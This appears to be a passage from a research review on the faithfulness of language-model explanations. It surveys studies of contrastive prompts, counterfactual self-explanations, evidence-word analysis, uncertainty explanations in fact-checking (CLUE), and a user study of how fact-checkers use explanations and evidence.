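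Other measures of faithfulness also diverge in experiments. Sun and collaborators trained three medium-sized models to do better on one measure at a time, then tested them on the rest of a set of six. Some measures involved altering the prompt or the reasoning, while others involved removing from the model's parameters knowledge that the reasoning expressed. Improvement on one measure of the first type did not usually carry over to others of that type. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) also found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that faithfulness measures can disagree substantially. A developer who reports a single faithfulness score may therefore have chosen a measure on which the model does better than it does on others.

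### Asking "why this rather than that?"

If contrast helps people explain things, asking a model a contrastive question might also make its explanations more faithful. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by comparing answers to "why this rather than that?" with answers to a plain "why?" Most work on contrastive prompts has had other aims. Besch and Gerstenberg, who found that language models do not reliably infer an unstated foil, cite studies in which such prompts improved accuracy or produced explanations that people preferred. *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (2021) comes closer to testing faithfulness. Its models based their decisions on contrastive explanations, and flipping the fact and foil often affected those decisions as expected.

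*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. Models chose between several candidates, each with a short profile, and could explain a rejection by naming something the candidate's profile lacked. In a pilot with three models and 40 questions, they gave this kind of reason in 72.5% of cases when asked for it and in 20.8% when not. About 68% of the specific complaints were true whether or not the models were asked for this kind of reason. In the rest, the profile contained the fact that the model said was missing. Asking for a contrast produced more contrastive explanations but not more accurate ones. The pilot was small, and a complaint can be true without being the reason for the rejection.

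Rastogi then supplied the missing information to test whether these objections affected the choice of answer. One question asked which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B rejected a candidate because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, the model switched to that candidate. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not have this effect.

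Across 387 questions and three models, cases where only the missing fact changed the model's choice were 3.6 times as common as cases where only the irrelevant sentence did. The published confidence interval implies about 25 cases against 7, so for more than 90% of questions the missing fact did no more than the irrelevant sentence. The other complaints may still be true, since a candidate can gain a missing fact and still be the worse choice. The effect was not statistically significant with three other models or with six candidates instead of four. In the six-candidate version, even the irrelevant sentence changed more choices when added to the profile the model had criticised than to one it had not mentioned, so some of the effect is unrelated to the content of the complaint.

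A model can also write its own counterfactual explanation, without an external search by a prompt-editing method such as CELL. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models classify a text, edit it as little as possible to reverse their own answer, then classify the edited version. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

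In one condition, the models first identified the main evidence for their answer and then edited that evidence. Their edits became smaller and more closely matched the evidence that people had marked, but they reversed the answer less often. The prompt had made the explanations more plausible but less faithful. A contrastive prompt could do the same, so higher ratings from readers would not show that the explanations were more faithful.

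Researchers could easily test this directly by asking a model both kinds of question and measuring which explanations better predict its choices between the fact and the foil. The model should have at least three possible outputs, because with only two, as in the main experiments of Mayne and colleagues and those of Kalyvas and colleagues, even a plain "why?" has an obvious foil.

### Words that support or contradict the answer

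Researchers can also examine which evidence an explanation cites. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 label over 100,000 texts, including film reviews and news articles, and explain its labels. Patil also trained simple linear classifiers on the same tasks, used their weights to list the strongest supporting and contradicting words in each text, and counted how many appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation.

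When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones than when it was wrong. This held on all three datasets, whether Patil used the top three, five or seven words of each type. A loan officer might hope to use this pattern as a warning, for example by rechecking an approval if its explanation repeatedly mentions missed payments.

The word lists come from a different model, so the pattern is not evidence of faithfulness, as Patil notes. DeepSeek-R1 also did not depend much on the listed words. Its accuracy on news articles was 84.8% when Patil removed the top supporting words and 85.4% when Patil removed random words. The definition of support may also be a problem. The calculation, as Patil describes it, measures support relative to the linear classifier's label. If that classifier is right and DeepSeek-R1 is wrong, a word that supports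 DeepSeek-R1's answer counts as contradicting, which would produce part of the pattern automatically.

### Explaining why a model is uncertain

A fact-checker who reads that a model is 60% sure of its verdict learns nothing about the cause of its doubt. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, a study that forms part of Sun's thesis, developed a method called CLUE to supply the cause. The model receives a claim and two pieces of evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. CLUE measures uncertainty by the entropy of the three probabilities,

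u = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is 0 when the model is certain and about 1.10 when all three are equal. The loan classifier's probabilities of 68%, 30% and 2% give about 0.7.

CLUE then uses the model's attention, the internal weights that link words to one another, to find pairs of phrases that matter to the verdict. A second language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. Finally, the first model writes an explanation based on the three most important pairs. A stronger version also reduces the first model's attention to other words as it writes.

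To test faithfulness, the team inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the input and checked whether explanations were more likely to mention the words that changed the model's uncertainty most. With an ordinary prompt the correlation was slightly negative, between −0.03 and −0.13, so explanations were slightly more likely to mention the less influential words. The stronger version of CLUE consistently raised the correlation, but only to between 0.02 and 0.10, which is still weak. Even the best explanations mentioned only 44% of the phrase pairs that CLUE had supplied.

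Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the ordinary prompt and one from each version of CLUE. A CLUE explanation ranked first for overall quality 68% of the time, but chance would give 67% because two of the three explanations came from CLUE. The advantage was clearer for avoiding redundancy, where a CLUE explanation ranked first 76% of the time. People ranked the simpler version of CLUE slightly higher overall, although the stronger version was more faithful.

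### What fact-checkers do with explanations and evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on 208 people. Each person judged eight claims with help from an AI that was wrong about half of them. One group read explanations of the AI's uncertainty, another read explanations of its verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. Everyone could open the two evidence documents on the same screen. For each claim, they chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

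| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts used | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Decisions based partly on the evidence | 65% | 71% | 68% |
| Participants who opened every document | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The kind of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. People found explanations helpful, and one wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". But they reported relying on the evidence more than on anything else, and those without an explanation read more of the evidence. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, though both links were weak.

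The researchers edited some explanations for consistency, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to a model's unedited text. They also made the evidence easy to access. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people opened the links only 10% to 28% of the time.

Evidence can help people check whether an answer is right without showing them why the model gave it. If the bank attached the payment records to its letter, the applicant could spot a payment that the bank had wrongly marked as missed, but she couldn't tell from the records whether missed payments were why the model declined her.
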